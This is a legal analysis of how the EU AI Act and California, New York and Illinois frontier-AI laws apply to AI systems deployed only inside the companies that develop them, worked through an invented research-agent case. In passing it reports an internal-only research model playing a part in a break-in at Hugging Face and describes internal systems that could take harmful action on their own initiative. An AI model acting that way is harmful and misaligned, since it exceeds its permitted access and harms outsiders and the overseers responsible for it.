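# How existing law applies to AI systems used only inside the company that develops them

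## Establishing the facts: what internal use is and what can bring it under a law

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The leading AI companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before releasing them to customers, and some systems are never released. Staff use internally deployed systems to write software, run experiments and help train the next model.

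Much of the law on dangerous products applies when a company sells a product or supplies it to someone else, and a company that keeps a system to itself does neither. Other laws do not depend on a sale. Some cover use, some cover sharing technology with foreign nationals, some cover injuries, and others apply to companies because of their size or to directors because of their role. Lawyers and researchers disagree about which of these laws cover an unreleased system, and the answer depends on who uses it, where they are and what they do with it. A lawyer, regulator or board member checking a company's position therefore has to establish those facts first.

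### What counts as internal deployment

The standard definition of internal use goes back to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The paper defines it as access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". External deployment, its opposite, means making a system available to customers, the public or any other third party.

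The definition concerns AI systems. An AI system is a model (the trained network) together with the software, tools and permissions that let it act. A company can sell a model to the public and also run it in-house as part of a different system, such as one that can read the company's private code and start jobs on its servers. That system is internal even though the model is on sale.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development. During development, engineers are still building the system, and it is not yet operational. Deployment begins once the system performs tasks and produces value for the company, even if no outsider knows about it.

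Testing is harder to classify, because companies test and deploy a model at the same time. A team is testing a model when it runs it to find out what it can do, and deploying it when it runs it to get its own work done. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Late in training, Anthropic gave staff several snapshots of the model for "provisional internal use and evaluation", and a growing number of them adopted it. A company could accurately call that period either testing or deployment. Where a law exempts research or testing, that choice may determine whether the law applies.

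Definitions of internal use also differ on whether outsiders can have access. Pistillo notes that one group of researchers still counts a system as internal when a few outside experts have access, while Meta's definition covers only models exclusively available to its own personnel. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues drop exclusivity altogether. They define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operating infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. They worry that the standard definition leaves out a model that customers can buy and that also helps to train its successor. That is a good reason to use their definition when the question is safety. The exclusive definition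 works better for a legal check, because so many laws depend on whether anyone outside the company has received the system, though the list of privileged tasks still helps in working out what a system is for.

### The forms it takes

Most known cases of internal deployment are a stage on the way to a product, but a company may also keep a model internal permanently, either because it fears what buyers would do with it or because it wants to keep the advantage. Both motives are visible in 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said that it did not plan a general release. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, from more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared some unreleased models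 were too unsafe to release. On the commercial side, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) expects companies to grow reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, since the buyers would include their competitors. A law that applies only on sale would not cover a model withheld for either reason, even if the company withheld it because it considered the model too dangerous to sell.

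Internal use ranges from light help, such as drafting a document for an employee in the legal or personnel department, to nearly independent work, in which the system designs experiments, writes the code and runs for long stretches with little human steering. Companies have pushed this independence furthest in AI research. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites OpenAI's own figures for its research organisation, where by mid-August 2026 AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Some of those agents may have been released models, but the figure gives an idea of how much of the work inside a developer is not done directly by people.

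Internal versions also tend to have fewer safeguards. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters, but their own researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Anthropic, for instance, used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial measuring how much the model could help people with virology tasks, according to Delaney and colleagues. The company knows who its internal users are and accepts the risk in exchange for better performance.

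Internal systems usually have wider permissions than public ones. Kwon and Casper list permission to read private codebases, write to experimental code, launch training runs and connect to other internal AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite the standing instructions that govern the system's behaviour. A public chatbot has none of this, so safety tests on the released product may reveal little about how the same model behaves inside the company.

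### How far internal models run ahead of public ones

The classic example is GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for roughly six months before its public launch in March 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the interval has since shortened, citing GPT-5, which contractors safety-tested for three weeks. That comparison is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the three weeks are only the time that one outside evaluator had access, and OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer.

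Better dates exist for Mythos Preview. An early version was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Other system cards from 2026 confirm internal use before release but don't date it. Pistillo cites the card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports that Anthropic used versions of the model "substantially internally" before deploying it, and the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which mentions internal use of a pre-final version.

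Since the summer there has been evidence about capability as well as time. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal system labelled Model 2, and Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) highlighted that it was stronger than Claude Mythos 5, then the company's top public model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

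The fullest measurement so far comes from a second METR study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), its appendix lists four unreleased models, the newest of which, Model 4, finished training in September or October. On Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, Model 4 scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, the best public Claude model in the comparison. We can't convert that gap into months without knowing how fast the index rises, and any such gap goes out of date with the next release. But the unreleased model was clearly ahead, and this affects how outsiders judge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone looking only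 at public models could argue that progress had not sped up apart from one jump. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

The companies openly acknowledge that a lead of this kind has business value. Liberty quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, on the period when OpenAI's staff had the model Astra and the public did not. He said this was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage and that some plans had moved forward by six months.

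### Five triggers

A trigger is the event that makes a law's duties apply. Five triggers matter for internal deployment: supply to others, use, transfer to a particular person, harm, and a duty attached to a company or its officers.

The oldest trigger in product regulation is supply to others. In EU product law, this is called placing on the market, which means first supplying a product on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. Kwon and Casper trace the trigger to two assumptions that fit most goods: that development ends before deployment starts, and that the danger comes from what happens outside the factory. A developer that keeps a system to itself does not set off this trigger. Whether it applies is arguable when someone slightly outside the company gets access, such as a contractor, a testing firm or a sister company.

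A law triggered by use can apply even if the developer never supplies the system to anyone else. Under the EU AI Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. California and New York go further and mention internal use explicitly. Their laws require large frontier developers, meaning companies above set thresholds of training compute and annual revenue, to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a similar but stricter rule. Patel (2026) reports in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the rule would make a developer wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require that the public have access to the model during the wait, which would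 make external deployment a condition of using the model internally for that purpose.

Export controls are triggered by a transfer to a particular person. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export." The release can be between two employees of the same firm, so export controls may apply to a system the company has never shown to a customer.

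A claim under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, requires that someone was harmed. Negligence claims also require a failure to take reasonable care, but strict liability claims do not. Delaney and colleagues describe two ways an internal system could cause harm. It could take harmful action on its own initiative, or an insider could misuse it. Either could lead to a cyberattack on outsiders or the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Keeping a system in-house lowers some of these risks, but a system with a network connection and wide permissions can still do damage outside the company.

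Some duties apply to a company or its officers before any event involving a model. Under their oversight duty, directors of a Delaware corporation must set up a system for monitoring serious risks and heed its findings. A company that sells shares to the public owes its investors accurate disclosures. These duties depend mainly on how serious the risk is to the business, and less on whether it comes from a product or a research tool.

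A single statute can combine triggers. Duties under the California law depend on both the developer's size and what it does with its models, so a small company using the same system in the same way would have fewer. Data protection law applies to the processing of personal data whether or not a system is released, so it covers a company that trains or runs a system on such data in-house.

### The facts to collect, and an invented case

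Suppose a US developer with annual revenue of $2 billion has trained a research agent, an AI system that carries out long technical tasks with little supervision. Training took 3×10^26 arithmetic operations. The company never releases the agent. Only its staff use it, including foreign nationals in California and a team in Dublin, to write training code for the company's next model. This report applies each body of law to these same facts.

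| Fact | What to find out | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | How many, at what level; any contractors or outside testers | Staff only |
| Place | Where users sit, where the system runs, which legal entity employs the users | California and Dublin |
| Nationality | Citizenship and immigration status of each user | Includes foreign nationals in California |
| Training compute | Total operations used to train the model | 3×10^26 |
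| Revenue | Annual revenue of the company and its affiliates | $2 billion |
| Purpose | Every task the system performs, and whether all of it is research | Writing training code for the next model |
| Permissions | What the system can read, change or start without approval | Writes training code; the rest is open |
| Outputs | Whether code, data or products made with the system leave the company | The agent stays inside; the next model may not |

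Compute and revenue are easy to establish because the company's engineers and accountants already track both. Permissions are harder. Charnock and colleagues suggest two questions that general assurances can't answer: whether the system typically runs unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. A board member can demand the answers, but an outsider mostly depends on what the company will allow. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data for its October assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

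Two rows of the invented case are less simple than they look. If the Dublin staff work for a separate Irish subsidiary, the parent has given the agent to another legal person, and someone could argue that this is supply. The purpose can also be accurately described in two ways. Writing training code is research, in that nobody knows beforehand whether the next model will work, but it is also ordinary production engineering for a company that sells models. The company's own documents will probably use both descriptions.

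## Checking whether the EU AI Act covers an internal system or model

In the invented case, the EU AI Act is relevant because of the Dublin team. The Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, never mentions internal deployment, so whether it applies depends on definitions that its drafters took largely from product law. Pistillo goes through them one by one and concludes that the Act probably covers most internal deployment, though he calls the question open. Andrš (2026) similarly warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that they cannot assume a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. She wrote after OpenAI disclosed that an internal-only research model had played the largest confirmed part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

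The Act has one set of rules for AI systems and another for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many systems. The hypothetical agent is a system with a model inside it, and a lawyer has to check the two separately because different events trigger each set of rules. The company might argue that a model used only to write training code is too narrow to be general-purpose, but a model that can carry out long technical tasks with little supervision can probably do much more than its current job.

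### The text in force

The first step is to get the current version of the Act, which the EU amended through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, effective 27 July 2026. In Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, the omnibus changed only the paragraphs on regulated products and data protection. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows no change to the general scope rule, the two research exemptions, or the definitions of placing on the market and putting into service. Analyses from before July, including Pistillo's, therefore still rest on the current wording of those provisions.

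The omnibus postponed the strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems in certain regulated products. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025.

### Whether the Act covers the system

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers "putting into service AI systems" in the Union, wherever the provider is based. The best textual evidence that the Act covers internal deployment is Article 3(11), which defines putting into service to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

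Pistillo builds the argument from the surrounding definitions. A provider is anyone who develops a system and puts it into service, for payment or free of charge. An AI system is a machine-based system that turns inputs into outputs, and the definition doesn't depend on whether its users work for the developer. The Act doesn't define "supply", but several other EU product laws equate it with making a product available. On that reading, a developer puts a system into service when it makes the system available to its own staff in the Union.

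The objection that a company cannot supply a system to itself is weak, because it would make the words "for own use" almost meaningless. A company could argue better from the details of two definitions. Article 3(3) counts a company as a provider only if it acts "under its own name or trademark", and an internal system may have only a codename. Article 3(12) bases a system's intended purpose on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, and a company may write little of that for its own staff. Pistillo responds to the second argument that if the provider meant to use the system internally, then internal use is the intended purpose.

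He leaves open what "in the Union" means, which matters for a system that may run on American servers. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, offers some help. Under it, a product is put into service when the end user first uses it within the Union. In the invented case, that would be the day the Dublin team started using the agent.

It makes little difference here whether the Dublin staff work for the developer itself or for an Irish subsidiary, because Article 3(11) covers both cases. In the first, the developer is using the agent for its own purposes in the Union. In the second, it has supplied the agent to a deployer.

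Article 2(1)(b) applies the Act to deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union", regardless of where the developer built the system or whether it supplied the system to anyone. A deployer is anyone "using an AI system under its authority" for more than private purposes. Pistillo suggests that individual EU-based staff of a foreign developer could be deployers. The employer fits the definition more naturally, because staff use the agent under its authority, but in Dublin the Act applies either way.

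If the company cut off Dublin's access but its California staff sent Dublin code that the agent had written, Article 2(1)(c) could still apply, because it covers providers and deployers outside the Union where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Recital 12 describes outputs as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and code is a kind of content. A much less plausible reading would treat the next model as an output of the agent, so that selling that model in Europe would bring the agent under the Act. Pistillo's example covers only research results that a foreign developer shares with its European staff.

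Pistillo also considers a broad reading of "placing on the market". The Act uses this term for a first supply on the Union market, which can be for use alone if it is "in the course of a commercial activity". The Blue Guide takes commercial activity to mean a business-related context, and a similar phrase in the EU's 2023 deforestation regulation covers goods that a trader uses in its own business. If the phrase in the AI Act is read the same way, a developer places a system on the market by giving it to its staff for work.

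Pistillo himself doubts this reading. It stretches the ordinary meaning of "market", and it would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. The drafters also wrote "use in the Union" in one definition and "use on the Union market" in the other, presumably on purpose. The reading matters more for models than for systems, because the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use even without it.

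If the Act covers the agent as a system, the invented company would have only light duties. Under Article 4, as amended by the omnibus, it would have to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use the agent. It would also have to ensure that the agent isn't used for practices that Article 5 prohibits. The high-risk rules apply to systems intended for certain listed purposes, which don't include writing training code. They do include evaluating employees, so the rules could apply if managers also used the agent for that. Even then, if the company had put the agent into service before December 2027, the high-risk rules would apply only once the company significantly changed the agent's design. Developers change their internal systems constantly, so this exemption might not last long.

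### Whether the Act covers the model

The duties to test for large-scale risks and reduce them fall on the model's provider. Article 2(1)(a) refers to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models". It also mentions putting AI systems into service, but not models. On a plain reading, a company that only uses a model itself has no duties as a model provider.

The main way around this is Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. It provides that when a provider "integrates an own model into its own AI system" and then puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", so the model rules apply alongside the system rules.

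Pistillo thinks most internal models meet this condition, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work, and adding them makes it part of a system. One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google used it to improve its data centres, chip designs and AI training, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. A model that no working system uses would stay outside the Act. Kwon and Casper reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning, so their agreement is little extra evidence for it.

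Recital 97 also contains a carve-out, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The model duties do not "in any case" apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and the use does not affect the rights of natural persons.

Whether the invented agent qualifies depends mostly on the word "essential". The agent writes training code for the company's next model, which the company will probably sell. The company would argue that its engineers could write the same code more slowly, and that the next model will run without the agent once training is over. A regulator would answer that the next model is the company's product and that the agent is helping to make it. It would help to know how much of the training code the agent writes and whether the company could realistically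 finish the model without it. The company's argument gets harder to make as AI agents take over more of the work inside developers. The company would also have to show that the agent does not affect anyone's rights, which is difficult if the agent chooses or processes training data about real people.

The carve-out for harmless internal uses is an argument that internal use can trigger the model rules, because the exemption would otherwise be unnecessary.

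The Commission seems to read the Act in a similar way. Its guidelines on general-purpose models list examples of placing a model on the market, and one of them, as Pistillo quotes it, is a model "used for internal processes". That example can't cover every internal process, since Recital 97 exempts some. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission enforces the rules for these models, so a company will have to deal with the Commission's reading before any case reaches a court.

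Pistillo also argues that it would be strange for the Act to leave out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, because it would still cover internal systems built on narrower models, which are usually less capable and less dangerous. This argument is weaker if only the model rules exclude internal use, because the system rules would still apply to the agent. Pistillo acknowledges that the Act may treat models more lightly on purpose, since other commentators have described the model duties as a light version of the duties for systems.

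### The case against coverage

The strongest objection to reading the Act as covering internal models is that the drafters knew how to cover internal use and did so only for systems. Article 1, on the Act's subject matter, follows the same pattern as Article 2. It lists rules on placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but for models it lists only rules on placing them on the market. Pistillo's best argument for covering internal models depends on a recital, which has limited legal force. He quotes a 1989 judgment of the Court of Justice, *Casa Fleischhandels*, that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation to be given to a legal rule". The Court added in the same judgment that a recital cannot itself be such a rule.

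Pistillo relies on this limit elsewhere in his commentary to reject a reading of Recital 109, which appears to exempt anyone who either develops or uses a model for scientific research. He argues that the exemption in Article 2(6) is narrower and that a recital cannot depart from an article. A company could similarly argue that Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting models into service and that Recital 97 cannot add it.

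A reasonable reply is that Recital 97 only explains what placing a model on the market means, and that the Act's definition of that phrase is broad enough to allow this reading. A company that dismisses Recital 97 also loses the recital's exception for internal processes, because it appears in no article.

Article 3(63) gives the company a second argument. It excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The agent's model does research and development, and the company has never placed it on the market. On this view, it is not a general-purpose model under the Act, so Recital 97's rule about such models does not apply. Pistillo applies Recital 97 first. On that reading, building the model into a working system counts as placing it on the market, so the exclusion no longer applies.

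The arguments on both sides are circular. The wording of the article slightly favours the company. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, so a model that also does production work would lose it. The article omits the word "sole", so under the article alone such a model might still be excluded. The word "before" favours coverage, because it describes a stage that comes to an end, and a model that a company uses for years and never plans to sell doesn't fit that description well. Coverage is probably the better reading, but a court could reasonably decide otherwise.

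The company's third argument rests on Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service. The company could say that the agent is still in testing, or that everything the agent does is development work on the next model, which is not yet on the market.

Pistillo answers the first version by arguing that Article 2(8) covers only work done on a system before it goes into service, and that the agent went into service when staff began relying on it. The article also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which is a problem for a company whose "test" consists of writing code for an actual training run. Recital 25 is the best answer to the second version. Under that recital, any AI system used for research and development "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation",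 unless it was built purely for science. The exemption may therefore cover the next model while it is in development, but not the tools used to develop it.

It is still unclear when service begins. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers planning, initial training and later refinement equally. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, a date would be hard to name because Anthropic gave staff snapshots of the model for both use and evaluation.

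### The scientific research exemption and the chemicals analogy

A company is most likely to invoke the exemption in Article 2(6). It takes a system or model outside the Act if the developer built it specifically for scientific research and development and puts it into service for that "sole purpose". The exemption also covers their output, so code the agent writes would be exempt too.

The company can make a good case that the research exemption in Article 2(6) covers its agent. It built the agent to do research, uses it for nothing else and will never sell it. Article 2(6) does not exclude commercial laboratories from the exemption. The EU's data protection regulation uses a broad concept of scientific research that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. The EU treaties also set the aim of strengthening the Union's scientific and technological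 base and the competitiveness of its industry.

Pistillo argues from the words "specifically" and "sole" in Article 2(6) that both the development and the use of the system must serve one exclusive purpose. He then points to Recital 25, which deals separately with "product-oriented research" and exempts it only until the resulting system goes into service. This separate rule would be pointless if research aimed at a product also counted as scientific research under Article 2(6), so he concludes that scientific research excludes research aimed at a product.

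The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as experimentation, analysis or research "carried out under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance, and it can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. Pistillo draws two tests from these definitions, one based on the scale of the work and the other on its purpose.

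In AI, small and contained experiments that do not aim to improve a product would be scientific. His examples are research on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network produces its answers. OpenAI, for instance, trained models similar to the outdated GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero so that researchers could follow the computations inside. Research would be product-oriented if it aimed to make better use of the chips that train the next model, or to design new training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems.

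The analogy is useful but has several weak points, some of which Pistillo admits. Scale is the most doubtful test. A tonne limit makes sense for chemicals because larger quantities expose more people, but a large project can still be scientific. Pistillo himself mentions the Large Hadron Collider, where one experiment had about 3,000 authors. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises an earlier version of his argument, accepts that the Commission might decide to include AI research on that scale.

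The idea of controlled conditions may even help the company. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance on REACH lists restricting a substance to qualified people as an example of control, and a deployment is internal because access to it is restricted. REACH also doesn't establish which test takes priority when the two conflict, as they would for a very large system that does only safety research. As adopted in 2006, REACH separately exempted product-oriented research from registration for five years, so a company could use the analogy to ask for more lenient treatment. Pistillo also has no decisive reason to prefer chemicals law to data protection law, which has no size limit and a broader idea of research.

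Purpose is a better test, but it can also be unclear. A new learning method may start as pure research and become the basis of the next commercial model a year later. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think early product development is similarly hard to tell apart from research in practice. They also worry that an organisation could run a harmful system on its own internal processes and call it research because it wants to see the results. The organisation would never face a challenge because the people affected would not find out.

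The invented company's case is not close, even without the analogy to REACH, because its agent writes training code for the company's next model, which is product-oriented research in any ordinary sense of the phrase. The analogy matters more for an agent that does only safety or interpretability research. A company with such an agent has one more possible argument. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo thinks a system built purely for science might qualify for the exclusion even if the model inside it is general-purpose. Another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view.

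Small changes in the facts could change the answer:

| Facts | System rules | Model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin staff use the agent to write training code | Apply | Probably apply, through Recital 97 |
| Dublin staff use it only for minor office tasks that affect nobody's rights | Apply | Probably do not apply, because of Recital 97's carve-out |
| Only California staff use it, but Dublin staff use its code | Arguably apply, through Article 2(1)(c) | Probably do not apply |
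| Only California staff use it, and its output stays outside the Union | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| The company built it purely for small interpretability experiments | Exempt | Exempt |

The company could probably avoid the model rules just by ending Dublin's access, even though this would make the agent no less capable or dangerous. A company's own use counts as "putting into service" only if it happens in the Union, and the provision on output covers systems but not models.

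### The duties that follow

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk (the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm). The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, and training the hypothetical agent's model took thirty times that. Article 55 requires providers of such models to assess and mitigate these risks.

Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. The recitals of the European Union's omnibus describe such codes as having "limited legal effect". A company that signs one is not presumed to comply with the Act, but it can rely on an approved code to show how it meets its duties. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show compliance some other way.

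The Code requires signatories to assess and mitigate systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including the period before release. As Pistillo reads it, they may continue to develop or use a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. Whatever the agent's status, these duties apply to the company's next model, which will come under the Act when the company releases it in the Union. This seems to conflict with Article 2(8), which exempts development work before release. The simplest explanation is that the duties become enforceable on release, but a company can't meet them then unless it did the work earlier. The duties cover the agent's own model only if the Recital 97 argument succeeds.

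Kwon and Casper note that signatories to the Code define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. A company could therefore treat its internal environment as low-risk and apply weaker safeguards there.

If the Act does cover the agent's model, the Code is directly relevant because its list of sources of systemic risk includes "capabilities to automate AI research and development". A signatory would therefore have to evaluate the agent for an ability it already uses every day. Some developers already run such evaluations on the models they release, but Pistillo points out that the models that do a company's AI research are mostly internal.

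Signatories also have to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a detailed Model Report. Kwon and Casper observe that this duty depends on placing a model on the market, and conclude that for internal models the authorities mainly receive the company's Safety and Security Framework, which describes its processes in general terms and includes no test results for particular models. This is hard to reconcile with their view of Recital 97, because if using the agent in Dublin places its model on the market, it should also trigger the Model Report. A company might reply that the Code's drafters were thinking of actual releases, and the Act does not clearly settle the point.

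The agent may appear in a Model Report even if its own model never needs one. Reports must describe, at a high level, how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. If the company plans to use the agent to improve its next model after that model is released, the report on that model should mention the agent.

Under the Code, serious incident reporting applies throughout a model's life, including before release, and covers events such as serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption to critical infrastructure. Kwon and Casper read this as including models that a developer never releases. But the Code applies only to models within the Act's scope, so after an incident with an internal model, a company would first have to decide whether the Act covers the model.

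The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, lists the four responsibilities they must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The company's framework must describe how it has assigned them. A board member could ask who holds each responsibility for the agent, since the company may have organised all four around its product launches.

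### Enforcement and rulings

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The invented company, with revenue of $2 billion, could face a fine of up to about $60 million.

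The omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. This extends to deployers "only when they are also the provider or form part of the same undertaking". In the invented case, the AI Office would supervise the Dublin team instead of the Irish authorities, whether or not the team works for a subsidiary. The wording also shows that in July 2026 legislators had in mind developers who deploy their own systems, which modestly supports the argument for coverage. The support is only modest because the provision determines who supervises a system that the Act already covers, and a developer that uses its own system may also sell it.

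The AI Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works and keep relevant data. It can also inspect business premises, question staff and copy records, but its right of entry covers only premises in the Union. Inspectors could visit premises in Dublin but would have to examine anything in California remotely. To enforce its orders, the Office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for the invented company would be about $270,000 a day.

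The AI Office first used its powers over model providers in late August, according to *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless that draws on a specialist newsletter. The office asked some providers how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use once a model is public. The Commission did not name the providers. Theft is also a concern for unreleased models, but the post does not mention any questions specifically about internal use.

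Whether the Act covers internal use was still unsettled when the main analyses appeared. Kwon and Casper described the key boundaries as untested in January 2026. Pistillo's commentary in May cites many judgments on the force of recitals but none on internal deployment, and Andrš still raised the question in September. Anyone relying on an answer should check for later decisions by the Commission, a national authority or a court. Enforcement could also lead to a ruling, because a company formally ordered to provide information about an internal system can ask the Court of Justice to review the order, and could argue there that the Act does not apply.

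## Applying the California, New York and Illinois laws that name internal use

Three American states have passed laws that explicitly mention internal use, which avoids the European dispute over whether a company can supply a system to itself. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of its wording and take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois delays some duties until 2028. Bills in Congress could override all three. For now, applying the state laws means working out which companies and models they cover, and how much they require for a model that stays in-house.

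### Who the laws cover

California's definitions are in section 22757.11 of its Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the section in full. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train a smaller model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

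Only a handful of models are currently large enough to be covered, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The invented company has three times the threshold compute and four times the threshold revenue. The argument that its model is too narrow to count as a foundation model is no stronger here than under the EU AI Act, because the definition depends on what the model was built for and what it could be adapted to do.

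Most of the internal-use duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are defined partly by revenue, and a company that only uses its models internally earns nothing from selling them. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model far above the compute threshold, use it only to build a successor, and still be exempt from those duties because it has almost no revenue. New York's original law would probably have covered such a company. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the original law defined a large developer by compute, and that an amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue figure.

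Location matters more in New York than in California. SB 53's internal-use duties refer to a developer's use of "its frontier models" without mentioning a place, so they cover the agent's use by both the Dublin and California teams. But section 1425 of the RAISE Act, in the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". If nobody in New York uses the agent and it runs on servers elsewhere, the RAISE Act does not cover it. The company might still have to register in New York because of other models it sells there.

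Crowell & Moring describes all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. That is a fair summary for public products, but it does not settle how the laws apply to a model that only staff in California and Ireland can use. A single remote employee in New York could change the answer. Illinois limits its registration rule to models in the state, but not its other duties. As written, those duties apply to any large frontier developer, though courts usually presume that a state's laws do not govern conduct wholly outside it.

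### What "deploy" means

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model they release, but not on models they use only in-house. Under section 22757.12(c), the report is due before or when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Section 22757.11(e) defines deploying as giving a third party access to a model to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A large frontier developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.

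Letting an outside firm test the agent would not count as deploying it, because the definition leaves out access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A contractor who used the agent to write training code for the next model would be a harder case, since that work neither develops nor evaluates the agent. The Dublin team's access probably makes no difference, even if an Irish subsidiary employs the team. SB 53 does not define "third party", but it adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own, and it would be strange to treat the same affiliate as an outsider here.

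### Managing the risk of internal use

The internal-use duties concern catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

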